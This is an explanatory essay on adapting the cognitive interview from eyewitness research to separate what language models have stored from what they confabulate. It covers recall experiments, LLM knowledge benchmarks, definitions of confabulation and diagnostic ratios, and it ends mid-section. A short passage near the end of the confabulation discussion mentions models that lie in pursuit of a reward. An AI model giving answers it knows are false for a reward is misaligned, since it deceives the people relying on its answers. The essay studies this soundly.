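# Eyewitness interviewing methods as a way to find out what language models know

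## The cognitive interview and how a language model answers questions

The cognitive interview is a protocol for questioning witnesses. The American psychologists R. Edward Geiselman and Ronald Fisher developed it in the early 1980s to help police get more correct detail from cooperative witnesses to crimes. The interviewer gives the witness four core instructions: go back in your mind to the scene, report everything, tell the events in a different order, and tell them from a different perspective.

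Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also answer questions from a kind of memory. Training on huge amounts of text leaves them able to reproduce many facts. They also make things up, and they state an invented date or book title in the same tone as a correct one. AI researchers mostly call this hallucination. Psychologists have an older word, confabulation, for when a person gives an answer as if from memory, with no memory behind it and no intent to deceive. A way of questioning that distinguished stored facts from confabulated ones would be useful, and witness interviewing is an obvious place to look for one. Whether it can help depends on what the cognitive interview does for human witnesses and how much a model has in common with them.

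### Why the police needed a new interview

Geiselman and Fisher were responding to a gap in police training. A 1975 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had concluded that whether police solve a case depends more on information from victims and witnesses than on anything else. Yet in *Memory Enhancement Techniques for Interviewing Victims and Witnesses of Crime*, Geiselman, Fisher and colleagues told the US Department of Justice that more than half of the departments RAND surveyed gave new investigators no formal training. Detectives learned to interview on the job and by intuition.

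Hypnosis was the one dramatic memory aid that police used, but many experiments found no benefit. Some researchers reported that hypnotised witnesses invented more, were more easily swayed by leading questions and felt more confident in distorted memories. Several US states had restricted such testimony in court.

Most other memory techniques are used during learning, but people rarely try to memorise a robbery while it is happening. Geiselman and Fisher therefore focused on how witnesses search their memory afterwards, using two principles from laboratory research. The first is that a memory consists of many elements, and a cue (anything in the question or its surroundings that helps bring a stored item to mind) works better the more elements it shares with the memory. The second is that several routes lead to the same memory, so a detail that one cue fails to bring back may be recalled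 with another.

### The four instructions

Two of the instructions are meant to increase the overlap between cue and memory. To reinstate the context, the interviewer says, "Try to reconstruct in your mind the context surrounding the incident." The witness thinks about the room, the furniture, the weather, the light, any smells, and how he or she felt at the time. To get a full report, the interviewer explains that people often hold back what seems unimportant, and asks, "Please do not edit anything out of your report." Witnesses seldom know which details a detective can use, and recalling a trivial detail may help them recall an important one.

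The other two instructions give the witness more ways to retrieve the memory. After recounting the events from beginning to end, the witness recounts them backwards, or starts with "the thing that impressed you the most" and works outwards. Finally, the witness changes perspective: "try to place yourself in the role of a prominent character" and think about what that person must have seen. After the main account, the interviewer gives smaller prompts for particular kinds of detail. For instance, a witness who can't remember a name goes through the alphabet looking for its first letter.

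Geiselman and Fisher (1985) gave a reason that concerned false details for only one of the four techniques, telling the events backwards. In *Interviewing Victims and Witnesses of Crime*, they explained that people who recount a crime forwards tend to fill in the story from what they know of similar crimes, and that telling it backwards forces them to examine the memory itself. The rest of their reasoning was about helping witnesses recall more.

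The first tests went well. Actors disrupted a class, and students given the four instructions later wrote down more correct information than students told only to keep trying. In a more realistic experiment, 89 students watched police training films of violent crimes. Two days later, professional investigators, including police detectives, polygraph specialists and people from the CIA, questioned each student using the cognitive interview, hypnosis or their usual method. Research assistants checked every transcript against the film and counted correct details, incorrect ones (such as the wrong hair colour) and confabulated ones (such as a description of a face the film never showed).

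The cognitive interview and hypnosis both brought out more correct details than the usual interview, and the number of errors did not differ. The cognitive interviewers also asked fewer questions, about 55 compared with 69. In a repeat of the study with 51 non-students, the cognitive interview brought out 17 percent more correct details, again without more errors. Geiselman and colleagues took the unchanged number of errors as evidence against the idea that witnesses were simply more willing to report things they were unsure of.

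### What the 1992 version added

These experiments had ideal conditions, and the next step was to study real interviews. Fisher and Geiselman (1988), in *Evaluation and Field Implementation of the Cognitive Interview*, analysed 11 tape recordings from the robbery division of the Metro-Dade police in Miami, whose detectives averaged more than ten years of service. A typical interview contained three open questions and 26 short-answer ones. Detectives typically interrupted the answer to an open question after seven and a half seconds, and none of the 11 witnesses finished their account without interruption. After each answer, the detective asked the next question within about a second. One detective stopped a woman who was describing a suspect's height and asked for his age first. Some detectives said they asked questions in a fixed order because of the layout of the report form they had to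 fill in later.

In an earlier experiment by the same group, about 35 percent of the correct statements in an interview came in the opening narrative, which these detectives kept cutting off. Interruptions also break the witness's concentration, and after a few of them the witness learns to keep answers short.

The enhanced cognitive interview, which Fisher and Geiselman published in 1992, therefore kept the memory instructions and added techniques for managing the conversation. *Adapting the Cognitive Interview for Victims of Sexual Assault* (Fisher, Hopper and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The interviewer first builds rapport and gives the witness the active role, with words such as "you know what happened, and I don't". The witness then tells the story without interruption. Next, the interviewer asks open questions, followed by short factual ones to fill the gaps, and orders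 them by what the witness is picturing at the moment instead of by a checklist. The interviewer can also ask the witness to close their eyes, which helps concentration, or to sketch the scene.

### How much more witnesses report, and how accurately

Researchers have run between 120 and 140 laboratory experiments on the cognitive interview. *The cognitive interview* (Köhnken, Milne and colleagues, 1999), the first large analysis of these experiments, pooled 55 comparisons with nearly 2,500 people. It reports results as d, the difference between the averages of two groups divided by the spread (the standard deviation) of individual scores within them. Correct details rose by d = 0.87. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average witness in a cognitive interview gave more correct details than about 81 percent of the witnesses in the comparison interviews. Incorrect details rose by d = 0.28.

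Accuracy, meaning the share of all reported details that are correct, was 85 percent with the cognitive interview and 82 percent without.

A decade later, Memon, Meissner and Fraser (2010) reviewed 46 published articles, 20 of them newer than the first analysis, in a paper also called *The Cognitive Interview*. They also found a large increase in correct details and a small increase in errors. The rate of confabulated details did not differ between the two kinds of interview. Köhnken and colleagues had found that the enhanced version produced more errors than the original, whereas Memon and colleagues found that including recent studies of modified versions did not change the size of the effects.

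The small rise in errors is real, even though the first experiments missed it. It barely changes accuracy because witnesses already report many more correct details than wrong ones. Suppose a witness in an ordinary interview gives 30 correct details and 6 wrong ones, and a comparable witness in a cognitive interview gives 40 and 8. Detectives get ten more correct details from the cognitive interview, which may well solve the case. But one detail in six is wrong in both interviews, and detectives can't tell which ones from the second transcript alone.

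Field studies add realism without altering this. In Miami, detectives with training in the cognitive interview got 50 to 60 percent more information from robbery victims and witnesses than untrained colleagues did. Other witnesses corroborated 94.5 percent of the checkable statements after training and 93 percent before it. In Israel, Ashkenazi and Fisher compared second interviews with 60 witnesses and victims of terrorist attacks. Those who got a cognitive interview the second time came up with about 42 new details on average, against about 12 for those who got another standard interview, and senior investigators who did not know which interview was which rated the new details from the cognitive interview as more useful. (Fisher, one of the protocol's inventors, took part in both studies and in the review that describes them.)

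None of this measures whether the protocol separates true details from false ones. Geiselman and Fisher designed it to get more information from cooperative witnesses, and it does. In the laboratory, research assistants identified the true details by checking them against the film. The pooled comparisons compare one group of witnesses' totals with another's, and don't follow individual details from one telling to the next. A large d for correct recall therefore doesn't show whether details that witnesses repeat when they retell events backwards are more likely to be true. To find out, someone would have to track individual details across the changes in questioning and see whether the true ones last longer.

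This matters for applying the cognitive interview to language models, because its appeal there is mostly the sorting. It is seldom hard to get a model to produce more text.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it calculates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, written $p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$, where $t_i$ is the next token and $t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}$ are the tokens before it. The calculation uses the model's weights, which are numbers, often many billions of them.

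Training sets these numbers. The training program takes a passage of real text, has the model calculate probabilities for the next token, and compares them with the token that actually follows. It then shifts every weight slightly to make that token a little more probable, and repeats this process over trillions of tokens. Developers call this phase pre-training. *Digital Forensics in the Age of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the text needs no labels because the right answer at each step is already in the text.

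After training on enough passages that link Canberra with the capital of Australia, a language model gives "Canberra" a high probability after "The capital of Australia is". Saying that a model has stored a fact means only that its weights make the right words probable in this way. The same weights help store millions of other facts, and they contain no separate entry for each fact that someone could look up as in a database.

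A second phase, post-training, adjusts the same weights on narrower material, such as sample conversations, people's ratings of different answers, and tasks with checkable solutions. It turns a program that continues text into an assistant that replies to questions. It also shapes those replies, including how long they are, how the model responds to contradiction, and how readily it outputs "I don't know". A chatbot's answers to an interviewer therefore reflect both phases, and a confident tone may come more from post-training than from the first phase.

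To produce an answer, the program picks a token from the calculated probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation for the next one. This always yields another token. If a user asks for the birth year of an obscure botanist, the probability goes to years because a year fits the text so far, whether or not the training text ever gave the right one. Once "1871" is in the answer, everything after it depends on it, and the model tends to continue with schooling and a career that fit that year.

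Many recent models generate working, often called thinking, before the final answer, and this can bring out facts that a direct answer misses. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that, in tests of 13 models on facts from Wikipedia, thinking recovered 40 to 65 percent of the facts that the models had encoded but did not give when asked directly. A fact counts as encoded, roughly, if the model can reproduce it in at least one setting close to the text it learned it from. This recovery is the best reason to take the analogy with witnesses seriously, because Fisher and Geiselman assumed that people store more than they can recall at any one time, and something similar seems to be true of models.

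### Why the same question can get different answers

The program can pick the most probable next token every time, which is called greedy decoding and normally gives the same answer whenever the question is repeated. It can also draw the next token at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is called sampling. A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. A temperature of $T$ raises the ratio between any two tokens' probabilities to the power $1/T$. Suppose the only possible tokens are "1871", with a probability of 80 percent, and "1874", with 20 percent, a ratio of 4 to 1. At temperature 2 the ratio shrinks to 2 to 1, and "1874" turns up in a third of the answers. At temperature 0.5 the ratio grows to 16 to 1, and "1874" turns up in about 6 percent of them.

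Repeated questioning therefore gives a distribution of answers, which researchers can compare with the distribution from a group of people, as *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) points out. The same survey warns that results can depend heavily on the wording and even the formatting of the question. Temperature also makes it harder to recognise stored facts by the stability of the answers. At temperature zero, the program always takes the most likely token, so it can give the same confabulated year ten times in a row. At a high temperature, it will sometimes give the wrong year even when the weights strongly favour the right one.

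### What the model has in front of it

A model's only source of information besides its weights is the context window, the text it takes as input. This text consists of the developer's standing instructions, any documents the user has supplied, and the conversation so far. Chatting with a model changes the window but not the weights. A new conversation starts with a fresh window, so nothing carries over from the last one unless the software saves notes and inserts them.

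In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) show how much the context window can matter. They took questions that a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, had answered correctly in two different wordings, then contradicted the model with scripted messages until it adopted a particular false answer. They then asked the question again in 46 of these cases. The model answered correctly in 16 cases when the window still held the whole conversation, and in 42 when it held only the original question and a neutral acknowledgement. The weights were identical throughout, so most of the facts were still in the model after it adopted the false answers. The effect varies by model, though. For the Qwen and DeepSeek models in the same experiment, the difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

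A police interviewer cannot erase an earlier interview from a witness's memory. A witness who has accepted a false suggestion may remember the event that way from then on. Even a good interview affects later recall. In the Israeli study, 58 of the 60 people recalled something new the second time. Once its context window is emptied, a model has no earlier interview to build on or be misled by, so a researcher can ask it the same question a thousand times, starting fresh each time.

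### Where the comparison with a witness breaks down

The most basic difference is that the model was never at the scene. The first instruction of the cognitive interview depends on the witness having one event to go back to, with a place, a time and a sequence. A model's information about a person or a town usually comes from scattered mentions in many texts, some of them copies of each other and some of them wrong. It is unclear what "the context surrounding the incident" would be for a model. It might be the wording around the fact in an encyclopedia article or a newspaper, or a blend of the two that no single document contains.

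Researchers can create something closer to a witnessed event by putting a text in the context window. In *Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models* (2026), the models get the complete text of Agatha Christie's *The Murder of Roger Ackroyd* and then have to say which of two passages came first. The novel is a single source with a definite order, and the experimenter can check answers against it, as Geiselman's assistants could with the film. But the novel is still in the window while the model answers, so the model is more like a witness questioned while the film is playing, and the test reveals little about facts that exist only in the weights.

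Some of the 1992 additions apply to language models better than others. Interviewers build rapport to calm a frightened witness and stay silent to let the witness concentrate, but a model has no evident need for either. Interviewers can also ask a model open questions first, but its opening account, including any mistakes, then stays in the context window and influences every later answer. Only an experiment could show whether that helps or harms.

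A brief search found no study that used the complete protocol to interview a language model. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024) reverses the roles, with GPT-4 interviewing human witnesses.

The nearest attempt is *Have You Ever Seen Them?* (Zhu and Yang, 2026), which borrows from several schools of police interviewing to find out whether a model's training text contained information about a given person or organisation. Zhu and Yang give the model a name, with a list of related names as clues, and ask who or what the name refers to. They then repeat the question with the clues shuffled, adapting the cognitive interview's change of order, and with different selections of clues, adapting its change of perspective. If the answers remain similar, a classifier labels the name as present in the training text. For comparison, they use invented names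 made by joining halves of two real ones.

These are loose translations. In the cognitive interview, the witness recalls the events in another order, while here the interviewer rearranges the question. Zhu and Yang also deliberately avoid dialogue, because conversations branch in ways that make results hard to reproduce and one early invention can derail all the questions after it. Another of their strategies runs the same question at different temperatures and treats the results as separate witnesses. Separate witnesses are valuable because each saw the event independently, but samples from one model all draw on the same weights, with the same errors.

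The method does well at telling real people from invented ones, but it tests only whether a name appeared in the model's training data, not whether the model's answers are true. If the training data included the obscure botanist and the model gave the same wrong birth year for her under every arrangement of the clues, Zhu and Yang's classifier would be correct to label her as someone in the training data.

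## What separates knowing a fact from confabulating it

A model that always gives the same wrong birth year for a botanist doesn't know when she was born. Using questioning to separate known answers from confabulated ones therefore requires a definition of knowing that includes more than consistency, and a definition of confabulation that doesn't assume how confabulated answers behave under questioning.

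### When a model counts as knowing a fact

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, by Nitay Calderon and colleagues at Google Research and the Technion, gives a usable definition of knowing. The definition uses only a model's outputs, because the companies behind the largest models release neither the weights nor the training text.

Their unit is the fact, and several questions can test the same fact. A fact links two things in the order the source text mentions them. One of their examples is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. A direct question gives the band and asks for the club, while a reverse question gives the club and asks for the band.

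The model answers each question eight times at temperature 1, and a second model marks the answers. The grade of a question $q$ is

$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q},$$

where $c_q$ is the number of correct answers and $i_q$ the number of incorrect ones. Partly correct answers and refusals don't count either way. A model that declined seven times and was right once would therefore get a perfect grade, though such answers were rare.

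A fact $f$ is encoded if the model gets it right in at least one setting that resembles its training text:

$$\exists\, q \in \mathcal{E}_f : \; g(q) > 0.5$$

The set $\mathcal{E}_f$ contains two tasks. In the first, the model has to continue the Wikipedia passage, which is cut off just before the answer. In the second, it receives the same passage followed by a direct question.

A fact is known if the model gets it right every way round:

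$$\forall\, q \in \mathcal{Q}_f : \; g(q) > 0.5$$

Here $\mathcal{Q}_f$ contains four questions, all asked without the passage. There is a direct question and a reverse question, each worded once close to the source and once more conversationally. For each question, if all eight answers are gradable, at least five must be correct. A model that scores 8, 7, 6 and 4 out of 8 doesn't count as knowing the fact, even though 25 of its 32 answers were correct, because it got only four right on the last question.

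Calderon and colleagues always test encoding without thinking, because a model that thinks step by step might work out an answer it never stored. They test knowledge both with and without thinking. They use the results to assign each fact one of five profiles. The table illustrates each profile with the Oasis fact and gives the percentage of all tested facts in each profile for three of the models.

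| Profile | What the model does with the Oasis fact | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Completes the passage with "the Boardwalk" and gets all four questions right without thinking | 61.6 | 72.2 | 36.2 |
| Recall with thinking | Completes the passage, but needs thinking to get all four questions right | 21.5 | 14.9 | 8.6 |
| Recall failure | Completes the passage, but fails at least one question even with thinking | 12.2 | 10.9 | 31.6 |
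| Inference without encoding | Fails both passage tasks, but gets all four questions right with thinking | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Encoding failure | Fails both passage tasks and at least one question, even with thinking | 4.0 | 1.6 | 23.1 |

The percentages come from 2,150 facts with ten questions each: the two encoding tasks, the four knowledge questions and a multiple-choice version of each of those four. Thirteen models answered them, with and without thinking, producing about 4.5 million answers. An automated pipeline wrote the questions and used web search to discard any with more than one defensible answer.

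GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models, the strongest in the test, encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but when they answered without thinking, they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them. Recall was worst for obscure subjects. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5 percent of the facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5 percent of those from the least visited. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6 percent of the popular ones but only 63.3 percent of the rare ones.

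Part of the gap between encoding and knowing follows from the definitions. A fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds on either of two passage tasks, but as known only if it succeeds on all four questions. Adding a passage task could therefore only raise the encoded share, and adding a question could only lower the known share. Wikipedia is also a favourable source, because developers nearly always train on it. But the definitions can't explain the whole gap. The pattern held when Calderon and colleagues raised the threshold from 0.5 to as much as 0.99, and nothing in the definitions would make encoded facts so much harder to recall when they are obscure.

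Changing the wording of the questions made little difference. In 104 statistical tests, models did equally well on conversational questions and on questions worded close to the source. The standard for "known" is strict mostly because it requires correct answers in both directions, and nearly every model found reverse questions harder.

### Available and accessible memories

Psychologists made a very similar distinction sixty years earlier. Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, called a memory available if it is still in storage, and accessible if the person can retrieve it under the conditions of the test. They thought much of what looks like forgetting is a failure to retrieve intact memories.

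To test this, they played word lists to 929 high-school students in the Toronto area. The lists gave a category name, such as "four-footed animals", followed by words in that category, such as "cow" and "rat". Half of each class then wrote the words they remembered on blank lines, while the other half had answer sheets printed with the category names. When the list had 48 words from 48 categories, the students with category names recalled about 20 more words, an increase of 126 percent. Both halves had heard the same recording in the same room, so the other students, or at least most of them, must have had the extra words in memory too.

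A student who sees the cue "four-footed animals" might write "cow" as a guess. Tulving and Pearlstone estimated how much guessing could explain, using the list with the smallest reliable benefit from cues. Students with cues wrote 3.1 more words than students without them, and 1.7 of those extra words were correct. Based on norms for how often people name each word when given its category, guessing would have made only about 0.16 of them correct. The other 1.4 extra words had never been on the list, so for that list the cues brought out almost as many additional false words as true ones.

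Cues raise the same problem with language models. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) took questions that models had answered incorrectly, supplied the first token of the right answer and let the models continue. Across 16 open models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on questions whose answers were longer than one token. A random first token lowered accuracy, so the benefit depends on which token is supplied. But the correct first token gives away part of the answer. Given "Board", a model that had never encoded where Oasis first played might well complete it as "Boardwalk", because few music clubs have names that begin that way.

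Sok and colleagues call errors that a cue corrects "cue-recoverable" and use "recall failure" only when they have other reasons to think the model encodes the fact. They found such a reason for most of the corrected errors, because the models could also reach the right answer by thinking, with no cue. The cue also worked better when the model had already ranked the right token highly. It fixed about two-thirds of the errors where that token had been the second to fifth most probable, and under a third where it had ranked below the top thousand.

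Multiple-choice questions are another way to look for stored facts that a model fails to produce. In *Weakness Localization Is Not Enough* (2026), models that failed to recall a fact still picked it out in 37.8 percent of cases. In *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), a model's score on TriviaQA, a set of open trivia questions, fell from 65 to 44 percent after further training on a specialist subject, while its scores on two multiple-choice tests held steady or rose slightly.

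On its own, the second comparison is weak evidence that the model retained the trivia facts, because the multiple-choice tests cover different facts. Recognition is also easier than recall, and a model can pick the right option by luck or by ruling out the others. Tulving and Pearlstone considered comparisons of recognition and recall only partly relevant for a similar reason, since people taking a recognition test see the whole item and only have to judge it.

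People would do badly by the standard that Calderon and colleagues set for knowing. Koriat (2000) describes an experiment in which people studied a list of words and tried to recall it three times in a row. They recalled only about half the words on all three tests. A single failure is therefore poor evidence that nothing is stored, and an interviewer who kept only what a witness said every time would discard many real memories.

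### What confabulation means

The term "confabulation" comes from medicine, and the Russian psychiatrist Sergei Korsakoff described it in patients with amnesia in the late nineteenth century. *Stranger than Fiction* describes Henry, whose memory is impaired by damage to the front of his brain. Henry correctly says that he is married with four children, but he says he has been married for four months when it has been 30 years. When asked how he could have four children after four months, he says that he adopted them, which is also false. He believes both answers. He has no reliable memory to consult, so he fills the gap with something that fits the rest of what he knows.

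*Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* describes how clinicians distinguish spontaneous confabulations from provoked ones, which answer a question. Henry's are provoked, and so are most of a chatbot's. His second answer also closely resembles what models do, since they tend to continue a text in keeping with what they have already generated. The resemblance is weaker when it comes to conviction. According to *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*, people who confabulate feel strongly that they are right and resist correction, whereas the small models that Dutta, Patil and Bajaj contradicted gave up even correct answers.

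Eyewitness researchers use "confabulation" more narrowly, as Geiselman's assistants did when they scored transcripts. Describing a coat that nobody wore is a confabulation, while calling a red coat blue is an error. Dando and Ormerod (2009), in *Effects of the Change Temporal Order technique on eyewitness memory*, applied the same rule to accounts of a filmed phone robbery. They ignored hedges such as "I'm not sure but I think" when scoring.

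This rule compares the report with the film and assumes nothing about the witness's mind. A wrong guess at the colour of a coat in the film counts as an error, even if the witness had no memory of the colour, while a clear memory of a coat from a different film counts as a confabulation. The rule is also awkward to apply to questions with one-word answers. If a model describes the career of a botanist who never lived, the rule clearly counts that as a confabulation. But if a real botanist was born in 1874 and the model says 1871, the rule counts that as an error, even if the model had no information about her birth.

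AI researchers increasingly used "confabulation" as a replacement for "hallucination". Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik (2024), in *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs*, argued that hallucinating means perceiving something that isn't there, and that a language model perceives nothing. *Confabulation* (2024) points out that many authors use the two words interchangeably. Those who define confabulation can mean nearly opposite things by it.

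*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) defines a confabulation as a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it changes with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used in sampling. For example, when asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets, a model given identical instructions sometimes names the correct variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D. The paper puts consistent errors learned from bad training text in a separate category.

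Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reserve the word for answers that stay wrong. They repeat a question in other wordings, with other instructions and at other sampling settings. If any version gets the correct answer, they call the original mistake a "semantic illusion", and if none does, a confabulation. The sotorasib answer would be a semantic illusion under this scheme. (Yarin Gal, of the University of Oxford, is an author of both papers.)

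Their test can count lucky guesses as knowledge, which is a problem for any method based on repeated questioning. Kim and colleagues treat a semantic illusion as a sign that the model has access to the fact, but a wrong answer counts as one even if the model answers only a single rewording of the question correctly. With about ten variants per question, 62 percent of the wrong answers from two small models counted as semantic illusions and 36 percent as confabulations. For the typical question in the semantic illusion group, one model answered only 17 percent of the rewordings correctly and the other 13 percent. Some of those correct answers may be lucky guesses. If a model with no relevant knowledge had an independent one in ten chance of guessing right each time, it would answer correctly at least once in ten attempts 65 percent of the time.

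Kim and colleagues note that more variants can only move questions out of the confabulation group, so its size is an upper limit on what the model can't access. They don't give a lower limit. Calderon and colleagues also need only one successful setting to count a fact as encoded, but they require most of the answers in that setting to be correct, so the success is much less likely to be luck.

Both definitions of confabulation have a deeper problem when used to judge interview techniques, because they decide the result before anyone runs the experiment. If confabulations are defined as answers that vary, a test of whether answers vary will detect them perfectly, whatever is going on in the model. If they are defined as errors that persist, rephrasing the question can never expose one.

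In *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* (2017), the philosopher Sven Bernecker defines confabulation by where the answer comes from. A genuine memory depends on an earlier representation of the past, so if that representation had been different, the person would now seem to remember something different. A confabulation lacks this dependence. For a model, the earlier representation would be its training text. If the model would name a different club for the first Oasis gig had the text named that club, the answer is stored. If the model would say "the Boardwalk" regardless of the text, the answer is made up, even though it is correct.

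Under this definition, a confabulation can be true, and it may or may not be stable. Below, confabulation therefore keeps its psychological meaning, except that stored support of this kind takes the place of a memory. The drawback is that nobody can tell where an answer came from by looking at the answer alone. Retraining a large model on altered text to check a single fact would be far too expensive, so experimenters have to rely on indirect evidence, such as the passage tasks.

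### Answers that are easy to mistake for confabulations

Suppose the botanist was born in 1874, but the only biography of her on the web misprints the year as 1871, and thirty other sites copied the error. The model answers "1871" however the question is worded, and names her when asked which botanist was born in Wales in 1871. This stored falsehood meets every condition for a known fact except truth. By Bernecker's criterion it isn't a confabulation, since a correct biography would have led to a correct answer. An interviewer without access to her birth certificate can't tell that the answer is wrong.

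A model can infer a correct answer without having stored the fact itself. Calderon and colleagues imagine a model that never encoded where Oasis first played, but has encoded that the band formed in Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a well-known club there that put on new bands. It infers the right answer from these facts. This is reasoning if the model presents the answer as a deduction, but if it states flatly that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk, it is presenting a guess as a memory. The same guess would be wrong for any Manchester band that started out somewhere else. The guess may also be very stable across rewordings of the question, because each one leads back to the same stored facts.

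An answer can be both a recall failure and a confabulation. A model might complete the Wikipedia passage with "the Boardwalk" but, when asked without the passage, say that Oasis first played at the Haçienda, another Manchester club. The model has encoded the fact but failed to recall it, and its answer is also a confabulation because nothing in the training text supports it. A model that makes up an answer may therefore still have encoded the right one, and the interviewer may need to try another cue.

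A model that lies, unlike one that confabulates, has the right answer available but gives another for some purpose. Farquhar and colleagues mention models that do this in pursuit of a reward. The hard cases involve instructions the questioner can't see. If a developer tells a model to play an ill-informed tour guide, and it sends a visitor to the Haçienda as the birthplace of Oasis, the visitor reads the same sentence as in the recall failure. Rephrasing the question won't help, because the instruction is still in the context window.

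### The test that every technique has to pass

Suppose an interviewer asks a question, changes something about the questioning, and asks again. The answer survives if the model gives it both times. How much this says about where the answer came from depends on a single number, the diagnostic ratio:

$$D = \frac{P(\text{answer survives} \mid \text{stored})}{P(\text{answer survives} \mid \text{confabulated})}$$

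Updating on the evidence multiplies the odds that an answer is stored by $D$. Suppose 140 of 200 answers are stored and 60 are confabulated, so the odds are 7 to 3. If 90 percent of the stored answers and 30 percent of the confabulated ones survive a change in questioning, then $D = 90/30 = 3$. The survivors are 126 stored answers and 18 confabulated ones, so the odds have risen to 7 to 1.

If 90 percent of both kinds survive, the ratio is 1. The survivors are 126 stored answers and 54 confabulated ones, so the odds are still 7 to 3. The technique is useless for sorting, even though nine answers in ten held up. Repeating a question word for word with greedy decoding is the extreme case, because every answer survives and the repetition provides no information.

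A high ratio isn't enough to make a technique good either. If 20 percent of stored answers survived and only 2 percent of confabulated ones, the ratio would be 10, but the interviewer would lose four-fifths of the stored answers. An interviewer also can't always multiply the ratios of two techniques. Two techniques that each have a ratio of 3 give a combined ratio of 9 only if the second catches confabulations as often among those that survived the first as among those that didn't. Two rewordings of one question, put to the same model, will often miss the same confabulations.

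Figures from Calderon and colleagues can be used to calculate a similar ratio for a real technique, which is letting the model think. Without thinking, GPT-5 failed to recall two groups of facts: 33.7 percent of all the facts, which it had encoded, and another 4.8 percent, which it had not. Thinking recovered 64 percent of the first group and 17 percent of the second, a ratio of nearly 4. The odds that a fact was encoded were 7 to 1 among all those GPT-5 couldn't recall directly, and 27 to 1 among those it got right after thinking. The ratio is rough because the 17 percent amounts to fewer than 20 facts. More importantly, calculating it requires knowing which answers are correct, and someone who could check that wouldn't need the technique.

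To calculate a true diagnostic ratio, researchers must already know where the model's answers came from, and count how many survive whether or not they are correct. For the numerator, they could use answers that the model also gives reliably when completing the original passage. For the denominator, they could ask about people who don't exist, as Zhu and Yang did with invented names, because no training text can contain their birthdays. But invented people may be an easier test than real ones. A model's guesses about a real but obscure botanist draw on her nationality, period and colleagues, which could make those guesses steadier.

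Even a technique with an excellent ratio sorts answers only by whether they are stored. Suppose that 20 of the 140 stored answers in the example are falsehoods from the training text, and that all the confabulated answers are wrong. Before the questioning, 120 of the 200 answers are true, or 60 percent. The questioning removes the same proportion of stored falsehoods as of stored truths, leaving 108 true answers, 18 stored falsehoods and 18 confabulations. The share of true answers rises to 75 percent, but stored falsehoods go from a quarter of the errors to half. The better the technique is at removing confabulations, the larger that share of the errors becomes.

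## Reporting everything or saying "I don't know"

A witness or model must give an answer in the first round of questioning before a second round can test it. People withhold many details because they are unsure of them or think them trivial. An interviewer who persuades them to withhold less will hear more correct details and more wrong ones, even if their recall is no better. The cognitive interview's results may therefore reflect a greater willingness to report rather than better recall, and the same could be true of any prompt that gets a model to list more facts.

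### How people decide what to report

Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, split the decision whether to answer a question into two steps. The person first judges the probability, $P_a$, that their best candidate answer is right. They then give that answer if $P_a$ reaches a threshold, $P_{rc}$, and otherwise say "I don't know". The threshold depends on the penalty for a wrong answer relative to the reward for a right one.

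Suppose a witness has 50 candidate details in mind and her confidence is exactly as good as it should be, so that 90 percent of the details she holds with 90 percent confidence are right, and so on down the scale. She holds 20 details with 90 percent confidence, and ten each with 70, 50 and 20 percent. Her report depends on her threshold:

| Threshold | Correct details | Wrong details | Accuracy of the report | Accuracy of the newly added details |
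|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 18 | 2 | 90% | |
| 0.6 | 25 | 5 | 83% | 70% |
| 0.4 | 30 | 10 | 75% | 50% |
| 0 | 32 | 18 | 64% | 20% |

Her memory is the same in every row. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.6 adds seven correct details and three wrong ones, which a detective might welcome. The last step adds two correct details and eight wrong ones.

Real people behave much like this. Koriat and Goldsmith gave 71 students at the University of Haifa the same 60 general-knowledge questions twice. In the first round, the students had to answer every question, guessing if necessary, and rate their confidence. In the second, they could skip questions. They earned one shekel for each correct answer. For each wrong answer, some lost one shekel and others lost ten.

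Students who had to produce answers themselves instead of choosing from a list got 47 percent right when forced to answer every question. When they could skip questions, 76 percent of the answers they gave were correct under the small penalty and 88 percent under the large one, but they correctly answered only about 38 percent of all the questions. Almost none of the improvement came from better answers, since only 1.1 percent of answers changed between rounds. Koriat and Goldsmith estimated the average threshold for answering at 0.61 under the small penalty and 0.84 under the large one. A single threshold for each student accounted for 92 percent of the decisions to answer or skip.

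Withholding answers helps only if confidence is a decent guide to the truth. In a further experiment, 30 students answered both ordinary questions and deceptive ones, such as the capital of Australia, which many people confidently believe is Sydney. The option to skip raised accuracy from 28 to 75 percent on ordinary questions, but only from 12 to 21 percent on deceptive ones, although the students used about the same confidence threshold for answering. Difficulty doesn't explain the gap, because accuracy rose from 11 to 63 percent on a mix of ordinary and very hard questions that was about as difficult when students had to answer everything.

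Witnesses can become less accurate without lowering their threshold for reporting an answer. In *Cognitive and metacognitive determinants of eyewitness memory accuracy over time*, Shapira and Pansky (2019) found that accuracy declines with delay because witnesses' confidence becomes a poorer guide to which memories are true, while their threshold stays the same.

### What "report everything" changes

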